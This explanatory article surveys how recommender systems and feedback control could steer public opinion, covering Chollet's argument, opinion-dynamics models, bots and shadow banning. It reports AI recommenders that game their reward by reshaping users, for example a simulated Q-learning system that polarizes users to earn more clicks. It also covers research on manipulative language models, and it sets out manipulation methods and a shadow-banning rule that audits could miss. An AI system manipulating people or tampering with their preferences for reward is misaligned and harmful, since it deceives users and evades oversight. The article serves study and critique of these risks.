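# How social networks and feedback control can be used to manipulate populations, and what advanced AI could add

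## What it means to steer a population through a feedback loop

A social network is an online service on which people publish posts, follow one another and react to what they see. The company that runs it records this activity, and its software decides which posts each person sees and in what order. The company can therefore both observe a population and act on it. Researchers in control engineering, computer science, political science and philosophy have asked whether someone could use these two abilities together to move public opinion towards a chosen point. That could be a network's owner, or an outsider who buys advertising or runs many accounts. The question now also applies to AI chatbots, which can learn a person's views by asking and can answer with an argument written for that person alone.

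A feedback loop is a cycle in which a system measures a state, compares it with a goal, acts, and measures again. Teaching material from Caltech describes this cycle of sensing, computation and actuation (acting on the world) as the central concept in control.

### The parts of the loop

*Introduction to Control* (Bernhardsson, 2020) reduces feedback to comparing the actual result with the desired one, then acting on the difference. A household thermostat does this. If the goal is 20 degrees and the temperature is 17, it turns the heating on and measures again a few minutes later. The controller is the part that chooses the next action from the latest measurement. It doesn't need a model of the house. If somebody opens a window, the reading drops and the heating stays on for longer.

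In a social network, the news feed takes the place of the boiler. Suppose an operator wants 60 percent of a town's residents to support a new toll road. The controller measures what residents do on the network, including their clicks, their posts, any messages the operator can read, and how long they spend on a story before scrolling past. It uses this data to estimate where each resident stands and picks an action. It has more options than a thermostat because it can change which stories each resident sees and who replies when a resident writes something. It then measures again, and for each type of resident it repeats the actions that worked and drops those that didn't.

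De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, write the user's half of this cycle as two equations. In slightly simplified notation they are

x(t+1) = f(x(t), r(t)) and y(t) = g(x(t), r(t)),

where x is the user's internal state (tastes, opinions), r is the content the system recommends and y is the behaviour it records. By the first equation, what people see changes what they are like at the next step. By the second, the record depends on the person and also on the content. That second dependence is a real handicap for anyone who wants to steer. A resident cannot click on a story that never appeared, and clicks more on whatever sits at the top. Residents also tend to approve of what others have approved of. De Pasquale and colleagues list these distortions as exposure, position and conformity bias. A controller that reads clicks may mistake an effect of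 its own ranking for a change of mind, which is roughly like hanging the thermometer on the radiator.

Broadcast propaganda does not measure how each person responds. A ministry prints a poster or airs a speech, and everyone gets the same one. Engineers call this open-loop control, which a Pearson textbook defines as control in which the controller does not use a measurement of the output. The difference from feedback control is one of degree, since propagandists have always had some feedback from polls or informers, but that feedback describes groups and arrives slowly. Cost also used to limit personalization. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) points out that a celebrity endorsement has to address many people at once because no company can film hundreds of personalized versions, whereas a chatbot can rework the message for one person.

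An operator who uses feedback to adjust messages does not need to know in advance which ones will work. Trial and correction can make up for a poor understanding of persuasion, provided that the measurements are accurate and people respond to the messages at all.

### Recommender systems and reinforcement learning

Companies have already built much of what such a loop needs, for commercial reasons. A recommender system is software that selects and orders the content each user sees. In the standard design described by De Pasquale and colleagues, a model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely a user is to click, watch or buy each item. The system ranks a large pool of candidate items by this estimate and puts the highest first.

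In one influential family of models, the software computes the score from two lists of numbers, one for the user and one for the item, by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products. Suppose each list has two entries, one for local politics and one for football. A user with (0.8, −0.3) and a story about the town council with (0.9, 0.2) give a score of 0.8 × 0.9 + (−0.3) × 0.2 = 0.66. A match report with (0.1, 0.9) scores −0.19, so the council story ranks higher. Real models of this type typically use between 20 and 100 numbers per list. The software infers these numbers from behaviour without labels, so the scores can reflect a user's interest in politics even if nobody at the company has ever recorded it.

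Such a system already sits inside a loop, since each reaction becomes training data for the next round. But it has no target opinion, and the usual design optimizes the next reaction without planning for what the user will be like in a month. Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns which ones bring the most reward over time, would let it plan further ahead. Just as a chess program trained this way can give up a piece now for an advantage many moves later, a recommender could show a post that earns few clicks today if such posts tend to leave users more active next month. De Pasquale and colleagues report that these methods remain largely experimental and that few production systems use them. Some control engineers want to go further in this direction. *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*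 (2026) argues that recommendation should be treated as a feedback-control problem because recommendations change the users whose behaviour the system predicts.

### Chollet's argument

François Chollet gave the best-known popular statement of the danger in March 2018, during the week of the Cambridge Analytica scandal over a political consultancy's misuse of Facebook data. Chollet, the author of the widely used machine-learning library Keras, was then a software engineer at Google. He made the argument first in a Twitter thread and then in an essay, *What Worries Me About AI*, dated 28 March on his website. He repeated it at length in 2019 on the Lex Fridman Podcast, in the episode *François Chollet*.

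Chollet worried less about privacy than about a social network's ability to both observe its users and choose what they see. Whoever controls the network can observe a person's state of mind, predict how that person would react to different pieces of content, show the one that pushes them in the wanted direction, and then observe them again. In machine learning terms, this is an optimization problem in which the thing being optimized is a person. The process can run continuously and on a whole population in parallel.

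He described five methods a controller could use to apply the push. Identity reinforcement exploits the fact that people hold political beliefs as part of who they are. The feed presents the view the controller wants alongside the markers of a group the user already belongs to or admires. In positive social reinforcement, the network shows a user's post that the controller favours to people who will like it, and their approval strengthens the user's belief. In negative social reinforcement, the network shows an unwelcome post to opponents, who attack. Sampling bias means choosing which news and which friends' posts a user sees, so that one view looks more common or better supported than it is. Argument personalization means finding out which content has moved similar people before and showing it to the user.

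The social methods are the ones a broadcaster could not copy, because they work through a person's own acquaintances and every individual message may be sincere. They can also silence people without persuading them, a weakness Chollet half conceded on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said a user who comes under attack will at least think twice before posting the same thing again, and may even stop believing it. Someone who has gone quiet and someone who has changed sides can leave the same trace on the network, so a controller that relies on posts could mistake silence for a change of belief.

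In the thread that VentureBeat quoted at the time, Chollet argued that the danger depends on four conditions holding at once: the algorithms have a complete view of what people do and believe, they have complete control over the information people consume, they keep getting smarter, and the human mind is "a static, vulnerable system" that does not improve to match. He added that none of this necessarily requires very advanced AI, and in 2019 he still held that AI "even in its current state", combined with people living more of their lives online, made mass control of behaviour possible. He did not say that anyone was doing it for political ends. He told Fridman that the recommendation algorithms of the day had no explicit political goal, though a government that seized a platform could give them one.

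This argument is about what a certain kind of system could do. It doesn't measure how much any feed has influenced anyone, and its conditions can be met to varying degrees. A platform has a partial view of its users and controls part of what they read. Only evidence can show how much of the influence remains when that view and control are partial rather than complete.

### The first replies

The Verge's *If Facebook controls your mind*, published on 22 March 2018 in answer to the thread, first disputed the condition of control. It said the argument would be truly frightening only if Facebook were people's only source of news, and Pew Research Center surveys showed that Americans used several. The article also cited research finding that political polarization had grown fastest among elderly Americans, the group least likely to use the internet. Its most quoted evidence came from Brendan Nyhan,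 a political scientist at Dartmouth College, who wrote that persuasion is "very difficult" and gave an estimate that seeing one more advertisement shifts the vote of about two people in 10,000.

Chollet and The Verge both held that political belief is bound up with identity. Chollet thought identity could be used to move people, while The Verge thought it made them hard to move, because people mostly feel first and find reasons afterward. The Verge argued that a friend's advice can persuade someone to switch brands but not parties. It said algorithms can probably strengthen what people already believe, but doubted that they can turn conservatives into liberals. If that is right, a controller could harden opinions or mobilize existing supporters far more easily than it could convert opponents.

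The figure of two in 10,000 describes the effect of one more advertisement, so it weakens Chollet's case less than it first appears to. In a passage that Nautilus reproduced, Chollet was discussing a company that decides which news and whose updates a person sees "over the span of many years". Small effects might add up over that time, but they might equally fade between exposures or cancel against opposing ones, as the effects of rival advertisements do. Neither Chollet nor The Verge offered a measurement of this, and much of the later research tries to provide one.

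The other objection was that Chollet had singled out Facebook. The journalist Glenn Greenwald praised the thread and added that Google, Chollet's employer, also exploited AI with little public oversight. Chollet replied that the resemblance was superficial. Only Facebook, he said, combined an opaque algorithmic newsfeed with large experiments on mood and opinion, an election scandal and leaders he called morally bankrupt. The Verge countered that Google's search engine sometimes returned falsehoods, that its subsidiary YouTube unintentionally recommended extremist videos, and that Amazon had microphones in people's homes. If only good leadership separated these firms from Facebook, it argued, a change of leader could remove the difference. The Verge has the stronger argument here, because Chollet's own case depends on what a system can observe and control, and the owner's character affects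 only how the system is used.

### Persuasion, manipulation and the pursuit of engagement

A feedback loop could in principle change minds in an unobjectionable way, by delivering sound arguments to people who would benefit from hearing them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses "persuasion" for any influence aimed at changing a belief or behaviour, and divides it by method. In rational persuasion, the persuader is open about their aims, offers relevant facts and reasons, and succeeds only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or weakens that scrutiny, for example by misrepresenting facts or exploiting a known bias. In what follows, "manipulation" means influence that works by deception, concealment or exploiting weaknesses rather than by reasons the person could inspect.

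Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in its 2026 revision, discusses one influential account that equates it with hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. The entry gives guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure as counterexamples, since they are hard to miss but most people would call them manipulative. One repair is to require only that the intention be hidden. Chollet's negative social reinforcement shows why this matters for feeds. The user sees the hostile replies, and may find real arguments in them, but cannot see that someone picked the audience in order to produce those replies.

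Feeds can also blur the line between persuasion and manipulation by selecting true stories that mislead as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises the same worry about accurate information in advertising. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) concedes that the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to sustain in practice, because many ordinary exchanges contain both. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the size of a change in opinion which of the two caused it. Akbulut and colleagues deal with this by measuring how often a model uses manipulative techniques separately from how far people's beliefs and behaviour move. They found that the frequency of these techniques did not consistently predict the size of the change.

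Opinion can also shift when nobody is trying to shift it. Most recommender systems aim to increase engagement, such as clicks, viewing time and shares, rather than to promote a particular opinion. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) says that a system nevertheless has an incentive to change people if doing so would raise the reward it receives in training. Even if no designer thought of it, a recommender rewarded for viewing time could increase its reward by leading users into a long video series, which they then keep watching because they have already put hours into it.

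How far ahead the system optimizes matters a good deal, because no single recommendation can make someone addicted. A system that maximizes total reward over many steps has an incentive to move users towards states in which later reward is easier to get, which is why reinforcement learning worries people more than ordinary click prediction. Burtell and Woodside suggest that users with extreme views may be easier to predict, so a recommender might gain by making users more extreme. They add that it remains unclear whether this happens in practice. Carroll and colleagues also caution that a system may not act on an incentive if it lacks the data, training or capacity to do so.

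An operator with a political target and a recommender that maximizes viewing time can both influence a population, but they leave different evidence. The operator's influence should point towards the target, and documents or code might reveal the intention. The recommender pushes users in whatever direction increases viewing time, possibly opposite directions for different users, and there may be no intention to find.

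### How studies report the size of an effect

The size of the effect is central to any claim about steering a population, and studies express it in several ways. For votes and yes-or-no answers, the usual unit is the percentage point. A rise in support from 40 to 42 percent is two percentage points but also a 5 percent increase, and headlines tend to use whichever sounds larger. Nyhan's two people in 10,000 is 0.02 percentage points. In an electorate of ten million that would be 2,000 votes, which could decide only a very close election.

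Many experiments ask for a rating instead. In the nine studies that Akbulut and colleagues ran with 10,101 participants, people rated their belief from 0 to 100, then either discussed the topic with an AI model for at least five turns or turned over cards of fixed text, and finally gave their stance again. The people with the cards are the control group. Views can drift between the two questions for reasons unrelated to the AI, and comparing the groups removes that drift. Because the cards also favoured one side, the comparison measures what a conversation adds to one-sided reading, which may be less than it adds to no information at all.

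To compare results across different scales, researchers divide the change by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely answers are spread. If ratings have an SD of 25 points, an average move of 5 points is 0.2 SD. If opinions follow a bell curve, that would move a person from the middle of the population to a position above about 58 percent of it. The average doesn't show who moved, since everyone could have shifted slightly or one person in ten could have shifted by 50 points.

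Every estimate from a sample also carries uncertainty, which studies usually show as a 95 percent confidence interval. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed the interval the same way, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true effect. The width of the interval matters as much as its midpoint. An estimate of 2 points with an interval from −1 to 5 is compatible with no effect and also with a fairly large one, so "no significant effect" would summarize it poorly. An interval from −0.1 to 0.5 around an estimate of 0.2 also includes zero, but it is evidence against any large effect.

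Another complication in real-life experiments is that people do not always do what researchers ask. Suppose a study assigns 1,000 people to leave a social network for a month and another 1,000 to carry on, but only 600 of the first group leave. Researchers compare the full groups as assigned, because the people willing to leave may have differed from the rest from the start. They call the result the effect of assignment to treatment, or the intention-to-treat effect. If that effect is 3 points, nobody in the other group left, and the assignment mattered only by getting people to leave, then the effect on those who left because of it is 3 divided by 0.6, or 5 points.

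These methods work badly when people in a network influence each other. If an experiment changes one person's feed and that person then talks to friends in the control group, the friends change too, and the measured difference between the groups shrinks. A change applied to everyone at once could have a larger effect than the experiment found, or a smaller one if people push back against a shift they notice around them.

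## Mathematical models of opinion under control

Opinion dynamics uses mathematical models to study how people's opinions change in response to other people and to what they are shown. Most of these models represent a person's view on one issue as a number, here from −1 (fully against) to +1 (fully in favour), and give a rule for calculating the next value from the current ones. Control engineers became interested in these models because such a rule lets them calculate how far a given feed could move someone's opinion and where that movement would have to stop.

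### Averaging and anchoring

In the DeGroot model, each person's next opinion is a weighted average of their own current opinion and those of the people they listen to. Suppose Ann gives her own opinion a weight of 0.8 and Ben's 0.2, while Ben gives his own 0.6 and Ann's 0.4. Ann starts at +1 and Ben at −1. After one round their opinions are 0.6 and −0.2, after two they are 0.44 and 0.12, and they eventually converge to about 0.33. Ann's starting opinion counts for two thirds of the final agreement and Ben's for one third, because he gives her opinion twice the weight she gives his.

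DeGroot's model predicts agreement on most networks. *Shaping opinions in social networks with shadow banning* (Chen and Zaman, 2024) calls this a flaw because real social networks stay polarized for years. The Friedkin–Johnsen model allows lasting disagreement by letting people's initial opinions keep influencing them. Each person has a stubbornness between 0 and 1. At 0, they average opinions as in DeGroot's model, and at 1, they never change their opinion. In between, their next opinion mixes that average with their initial opinion. If Ann and Ben each have a stubbornness of 0.2, their opinions settle at about 0.53 and −0.06, so they never agree.

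### Content as an input

A feed enters such a model as one more source of influence. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, use this rule for a single reader of a news site:

x(t+1) = a·s + b·x(t) + c·r(t), with a + b + c = 1.

Here s is the reader's initial view, x(t) is the current view, and r(t) is the position of the content shown. The weight a measures how strongly the initial view pulls the reader back, b measures how much of the current view carries over, and c measures how strongly the content pulls.

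Suppose a reader starts with a view of −0.5 and sees only content at +1. At each step, the reader's new view gives weight a = 0.3 to the initial view, b = 0.6 to the current view and c = 0.1 to the content. After one step the view is 0.3 × (−0.5) + 0.6 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.35. The next values are −0.26 and −0.206, and the view settles at −0.125, where the pulls of the content and the initial view balance. In general, the view settles at (a·s + c·r)/(a + c), where s is the initial view and r is the position of the content.

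The gain is how far opinion finally moves for each unit of difference between the content shown and the person's initial view. In this model it equals c/(a + c), or 0.25 for this reader. The content was 1.5 away from the reader's initial view, so the reader moved 0.375. The weight b does not appear in the formula because it affects only the speed. A reader with a = 0.075, b = 0.9 and c = 0.025 reaches the same final opinion but takes nearly five times as long.

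To bring the first reader to 0, the operator would need content at +1.5, but the scale ends at +1. No sequence or timing of stories can raise a view that starts at or below −0.125 above that point, because with content of at most +1, the next view is at most 0.3 × (−0.5) + 0.6 × (−0.125) + 0.1 = −0.125. For a reader with no anchor (a = 0), the gain is 1, and opinion moves all the way to the content even if each story has a tiny effect.

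### What feedback adds

Suppose the operator's goal is −0.2, which is within this reader's range. The formula gives a content value of 0.7. But the operator has guessed the weights, and if the true values are c = 0.08 and b = 0.62, content at 0.7 leaves the reader's view at about −0.25. A feedback controller, like the thermostat, does not need the true values. It makes the content slightly more favourable whenever the measured view falls short of the goal. The content gradually rises to 0.925, and the reader's view reaches −0.2.

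The same rule also corrects for disturbances. Suppose the original reader has a friend whose arguments lower the reader's view by 0.01 at every step. The controller compensates by raising the content from 0.7 to 0.8. If the friend lowers the view by 0.05 instead, the controller would need content at 1.2, but the maximum is +1, so the reader stays at −0.25. Feedback can make up for ignorance and interference only within a limit that the gain sets and feedback cannot change.

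All of this assumes that the operator can observe opinions, but platforms mostly see clicks. *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization* (Chandrasekaran, De Pasquale and colleagues, 2024) presents a controller that works from clicks. A neural network infers each user's opinion from how often they click on content that takes a given position. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a hidden quantity from noisy measurements, learns how changing one user's content affects the opinions of that user and everyone else. The controller then computes a small adjustment to each user's content that should bring the system closer to the controller's goal. To learn who influences whom, the controller has to add small random variations to what people see, and it waits 60 time steps between adjustments so that opinions can settle.

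The controller in this case had a benign goal, to get many clicks with little polarization. In simulations with 15 users, the controller that learned how users influenced each other had a polarization penalty about 9.3 percent lower than a version that treated each user in isolation, and it got about 1.3 percent more clicks. An operator could replace the polarization penalty with a target opinion, although the published guarantees would need checking for the new goal. The training data is a more serious obstacle. Before the controller could estimate opinions from clicks, the simulation ran 500 trials that showed users content at random fixed positions until their views settled and then asked them what they thought. A real operator would need something like a large survey linked to an experiment.

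### A recommender that follows clicks

Rossi and colleagues studied what happens when the recommender has no target opinion. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) describes their framework as one of the first to model the closed loop. Their news site has only two kinds of article, at +1 and −1. A reader with opinion x clicks on an article at position r with probability (1 + x·r)/2, so someone at 0.6 clicks on 80 percent of the +1 articles and 20 percent of the −1 articles. The site records clicks and shows the side with the better record 95 percent of the time. It shows the other side 5 percent of the time in case the reader's taste has changed.

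Under this scheme, the reader from the worked example, who began at −0.5, would get mostly −1 articles and settle at about −0.6. Most readers in the simulations also ended up with more extreme views than they began with.

Readers with weaker initial views can end up on either side. With a = 0.15, b = 0.7, c = 0.15 and an initial view of 0.3, the formulas of Rossi and colleagues give two average resting points, 0.6 and −0.3, and their simulations show both outcomes. Which one a reader reaches depends on chance in the early clicks. A reader who ends up at −0.3 has gone from mild support to mild opposition. The site's choices then appear justified by its data, because this reader clicks on 65 percent of −1 headlines and only 35 percent of +1 headlines. At 0.6 the same reader would have clicked on more articles overall, about 77 percent instead of 64 percent, but the site cannot learn this from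 its records.

More randomness weakens the effect but also lowers the click rate. For a reader with the same weights who starts at 0, raising the share of the less popular side from 5 to 25 percent reduces the average displacement from 0.45 to 0.25 and the click rate from about 70 percent to 56 percent. A site that chose at random would get a click rate of 50 percent.

Some of this follows from the click rule. Under that rule, a reader at 0 clicks on half of everything, so extreme readers yield more clicks by assumption. Chandrasekaran and colleagues had seven of their 15 simulated users instead click most on content close to their own view. In that mixed population, the recommender of Rossi and colleagues, which can only show the extremes, collected fewer clicks than one that could also show moderate content.

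The model also assumes that seeing a headline shifts the reader's view, whether or not the reader clicks. Rossi and colleagues defend this as the cautious choice, since any bias in the final opinion must then come from the selection of articles. They acknowledge that modeling a single reader with no friends leaves out social influence, which filtered political content more than the algorithm did in some Facebook research.

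### Planning ahead in a network

Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024), in *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks*, model the recommender as an artificial user in a Friedkin–Johnsen network who listens to nobody but whom others listen to. It shows everyone the same position at any given time, as a television channel does or as a platform might for a group of similar users. Opinions range from 0 to 1, and the limit from the worked example still applies. Permanently showing everyone content at 0 gives the lowest opinion each person can settle at under any constant content, and content at 1 gives the highest. These bounds depend on how stubborn people are and who listens to whom.

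They then compared two ways of maximizing engagement. The model-free controller shows everyone the current average opinion, which is the single position closest to everyone at that moment. The model-based controller is given the whole network and everyone's stubbornness, simulates the next 50 steps and picks the content that produces the most engagement over that period. No platform could have all this information, so the model-based controller serves as a benchmark.

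In 1,000 simulations of 20-person networks, the recommender performed slightly better with planning every time. Its effect on opinions was similar with and without planning. In the sparsest networks, the average user shifted by 0.5 percent from where they would have settled without a recommender, while the largest individual shifts were 92.5 percent with planning and 91.6 percent without. Sprenger and colleagues divide each shift by the opinion the user would otherwise have held, so a small change can produce a large percentage. On a scale from 0 to 1, a move from 0.02 to 0.04 counts as 100 percent. The average therefore seems a better guide to the effect on the population than the maximum. In denser networks, the shifts were much smaller.

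Planning made a real difference in one constructed case. Five users with opinions between 0.59 and 0.83 and almost no stubbornness shared a feed with a sixth, whose opinion was fixed at 0 and who had no influence on the others. The planning controller first drew the five towards the sixth so that one feed could suit all six, although it had not been instructed to radicalize anyone. It did 57 percent better on engagement cost than the model-free controller and shifted opinions 24.9 percent more on average. The result depends on everyone getting the same feed, since a recommender that could treat the sixth user separately would not need to move the rest. Sprenger and colleagues also doubt that a platform could learn how stubborn such a person is.

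### When the reward for engagement is too high

Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, allow the content to differ by user and topic. They combine the platform's aims into a single running cost, and the recommender chooses content to minimize its total over all future time. The table gives the six terms of the cost for one user and one topic, where x is the opinion, r the content, e the level at which the opinion would settle without a recommender, and r′ the content a neighbour in the network sees. The engagement weight is w and the other weights are 1.

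| Term | Form | Effect on the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | −w·x·r | Falls when content and opinion are on the same side, and falls further when both are extreme |
| Polarization | x² | Rises as opinion moves away from neutral |
| Deviation | (x − e)² | Rises as opinion moves away from its natural level |
| Effort | r² | Rises with the strength of the content |
| Exposure | (r − r′)² | Rises when neighbours see different content |
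| Mismatch | (r − x)² | Rises when content is far from the user's current view |

Only the engagement term can make the cost negative. Consider a user whose natural level is 0 and whose neighbours see the same content, so that the exposure term vanishes. For opinion x and content r, the remaining terms add up to 3x² − (w + 2)·x·r + 2r². If the opinion is at 1 and w is 2, the content that minimizes the cost is at 1, and the cost is 1. If w is 4, the minimizing content is at 1.5 and the cost is −1.5. Moving the opinion to 2 at this higher weight doubles the minimizing content to 3 and lowers the cost to −6. The minimum cost therefore keeps falling as the user's opinion moves further from 0.

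The switch between these two situations comes where the lowest possible cost at a given opinion is exactly zero. This happens when (w + 2)²/8 = 3, or w ≈ 2.90. Mariano and Frasca prove a general version for any number of users and topics:

deviation + polarization + mismatch > (engagement + 2 × mismatch)² / (4 × (effort + mismatch)),

where each word stands for the weight on that term. If weights differ between users or topics, the engagement weight and the mismatch weight in the numerator take their largest values and all the others their smallest. In their earlier conference paper, *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), the cost had no mismatch term and the corresponding limit was about 2.83.

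Below the limit, classical control theory guarantees that a best policy exists and that opinions under it come to rest. Above the limit, the design can be ill-posed, which means that there may be no best policy, or that the best policy may let opinions grow without bound. Some designs above the limit still work. Suppose the weight w is 3 and the user's anchoring strength is 1. When the opinion is at 1, content at 1.25 minimizes the momentary cost, which is then slightly negative, at −0.125. But in the model, keeping the opinion at 1 takes content at 2, which makes the cost positive, so the best policy still lets the opinion return to rest. If w is above 3.5, holding this user's opinion at an extreme lowers the total cost at every moment, so the total has no minimum.

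Mariano and Frasca construct five examples of failure. In one, the cost is zero whenever the content is a fixed multiple of the user's current opinion, such as three times as extreme. The recommender can follow that rule forever at no cost while opinions grow more extreme without limit. In another, the cost keeps falling the more slowly the recommender lets an opinion drift back to neutral. There is no slowest possible drift, so every policy can be improved on. In a third, a best policy exists but leaves part of the opinion dynamics unstable.

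Opinions can run away in this model only because it puts no cap on opinions or content. If opinions were bounded, a badly weighted design would more likely push people as far as their gain allows and keep them there. Mariano and Frasca also assume that the platform knows the network and can measure every opinion. Their result is therefore best read as a warning to designers about choosing weights, not as an estimate of what any existing feed does. Nobody has shown where a commercial platform's engagement weight would fall on the model's scale of weights. A later paper, *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, stays inside the safe range, where the best policy may be impractical because it may make each user's content depend on the opinions of everyone in the network. It presents policies that need only some of those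 opinions, and finds a trade-off between how local a policy is and how well it performs.

### Bots, targets and hidden posts

Someone who does not control the feed can still influence opinions by joining the network. The simplest way is to add a bot, an automated account, that always posts the same opinion. In the DeGroot model, if Ann shifts 0.05 of weight from her own view to a bot fixed at −1, she and Ben both end up at −1, although Ben has never seen the bot. With anchoring and a stubbornness of 0.2 each, the bot moves Ann's final opinion only from about 0.53 to 0.33, and Ben's from −0.06 to −0.18. A claim that a few bots can take over a network therefore depends heavily on the choice between these two models.

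The effect also depends on whom the outsider reaches. In the first version of the example, without the bot, persuading Ann to shift her starting view by 0.3 moves the final agreement by 0.2, while the same shift in Ben's view moves it by 0.1. According to Chen and Zaman, research on opinion manipulation has traditionally looked for which users to send content to in order to reach the most people or move the average opinion furthest. An outsider can often see who follows whom, but not how much weight anyone gives to what they read.

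Chen and Zaman model shadow banning, in which a platform reduces the visibility of a user's posts without telling the user, something only the platform can do. In their model, the platform can do this separately for each link between an account and a follower, and it recalculates every day which links to weaken. They assume bounded confidence, meaning that people move slightly towards posts close to their own view and ignore posts beyond a set distance from it. Under this rule, a bot at the far end of the opinion scale would also be useless. A bot could still gradually shift people's opinions by posting just ahead of their current views and moving as they move, but it would have to measure those views.

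To raise the average opinion, the platform hides an account's posts from followers whose opinion is higher than the account's, since the posts would lower those followers' opinions. To increase polarization, it hides posts that would draw people towards the middle. Chen and Zaman simulated this on two samples of 30,000 Twitter users, one from the debate about the 2016 US presidential election and one from the Gilets Jaunes protests in France. They limited the average reduction in visibility across all links to 5 percent. After a simulated year, the average opinion was 9 percent higher in the US network and 12 percent higher in the French one than without shadow banning. Shadow banning could also raise the variance of opinion, a measure of how spread out it is, by 40 percent in the US network and 60 percent in the French one, or lower it by 7 and 23 percent respectively.

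Lowering the variance needed less and less intervention because opinions in this model converge anyway, while raising it needed constant intervention. Shadow banning only removes posts, so it cannot push anyone beyond the most extreme opinion already in the network, whereas bots can introduce more extreme ones.

A policy designed to push opinion one way can look neutral, which is the finding most relevant to detection. The rule for raising the average opinion compares each account's opinion with each follower's. Almost every account has some followers whose opinions are higher on the model's scale, so accounts on both sides lose visibility. An auditor who counted restricted accounts by party could easily miss the policy. Knowing which followers had stopped seeing which posts would help, but normally only the platform has that information. *Social Media Suspensions and Shadow Banning*, an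 article from the business school Sasin, reports Zaman's warning that people's opinions may have shifted by the time anyone notices.

### What the models leave out

None of these studies observed opinions directly. Chen and Zaman came closest, with a neural network that scored each user's tweets between 0 and 1, but a user's average score measures what they chose to say in public. Some opinion models separate private beliefs from expressed ones, as *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* notes, but the controllers described above do not. A single number also cannot represent someone who supports a toll road at one price and opposes it at another.

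The weights are a bigger problem, because researchers mostly choose them. Chandrasekaran and colleagues and Sprenger and colleagues drew theirs largely at random. Chen and Zaman set the pull of a single post at 0.003 for everyone, deliberately below what persuasion experiments imply. Even a realistic value for one exposure would not determine the long-run effect, because the gain, c/(a + c), depends just as much on the anchor. With c = 0.003 and a = 0.3, the gain is about 0.01, and a lifetime of one-sided content would hardly matter. With c = 0.003 and a = 0.003, the gain is 0.5, and half of the eventual shift would occur within about 115 exposures. An experiment that shows people one message and questions them immediately afterwards cannot distinguish these cases. Researchers would have to continue the exposure, or return later to measure how much of the change lasted, and experiments on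 real feeds have done this only for limited periods.

Finally, the models in this group have one controller, while real audiences hear from several. The worked example can be extended with a second source that has the same pull on the reader as the first, so that a = 0.3, b = 0.5 and each source has a weight of 0.1. If the first source shows only +1 and the second only −1, the reader settles at −0.3, compared with −0.125 under the first source alone. The second source therefore undoes nearly half of the movement. If both sources use feedback, each will respond to the other until both are showing the most extreme content they have.

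## Simulated recommenders that learn to change their users

The planning controllers in the previous section were given the network's equations. An algorithm trained by reinforcement learning can work without them, because it learns from the rewards its choices bring. Several groups have run such algorithms on simulated users to find out whether a recommender trained only to maximize long-term engagement would learn to make users easier to please.

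### The decision problem

Researchers usually describe the recommender's task as a Markov decision process, which has five parts. The state is what the system has on record, such as how many articles of each kind it has shown a user and how many the user clicked. The actions are the items it could show next. The reward is a number for each outcome, for example 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The algorithm looks for a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, that maximizes the expected value of

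r(0) + γ·r(1) + γ²·r(2) + …

Only the next click matters when γ = 0, but when γ = 0.999, a click 30 steps later counts for 97 percent as much as a click now.

The state does not include the user's opinion. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, give the example of two students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. The recommender has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The hidden opinion therefore enters the model through the transition probabilities.

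Articles can also change the user's opinion, so the algorithm can raise its reward either by finding articles that suit the user's current opinion, as the designer intended, or by changing that opinion to match the articles. Kasirzadeh and Evans call the second user tampering. By their definition, an algorithm exploits user tampering if the same training would have produced different recommendations in a world where content had no effect on preferences. Researchers can test for this in a simulation by switching that effect off, but no platform can do the same with real people.

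### User tampering in a simulation

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that made 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user started with a 40 percent chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10 percent chance for each of the other types. A "moderate left" user started with chances of 30 percent for left-wing articles, 25 percent for centrist and 10 percent for right-wing. Two right-wing users mirrored these, and a centrist clicked on 40 percent of centrist articles and 20 percent of each other type. Whenever a left-wing or right-wing user saw an article from the opposing side, the simulation multiplied their chance of clicking on their own side's articles by a random factor that averaged more than 1, up to a maximum chance of 75 percent.

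The recommender used Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward for each action in each state and updates those estimates with experience. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing them with centrist and left-wing articles. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked. In the second half it showed left-wing articles to the users, who now liked them more. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrist articles to centrists, since the simulation offered no way to polarize them. The same three phases appeared with users it had not been trained on.

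A rough calculation shows how showing opposing articles first can increase total clicks. Suppose each opposing article multiplies the click probability by 1.1. Thirty left-wing articles would bring 12 clicks from the strong-left user. Seven right-wing articles would bring only 0.7 clicks but raise the probability to its cap, after which 23 left-wing articles would bring about 17. The increase needed is much smaller in longer sessions. Over 30 articles, a first opposing article increases total clicks if it raises the click probability by more than about 2.6 percent, but over five articles the increase would have to be nearly 19 percent.

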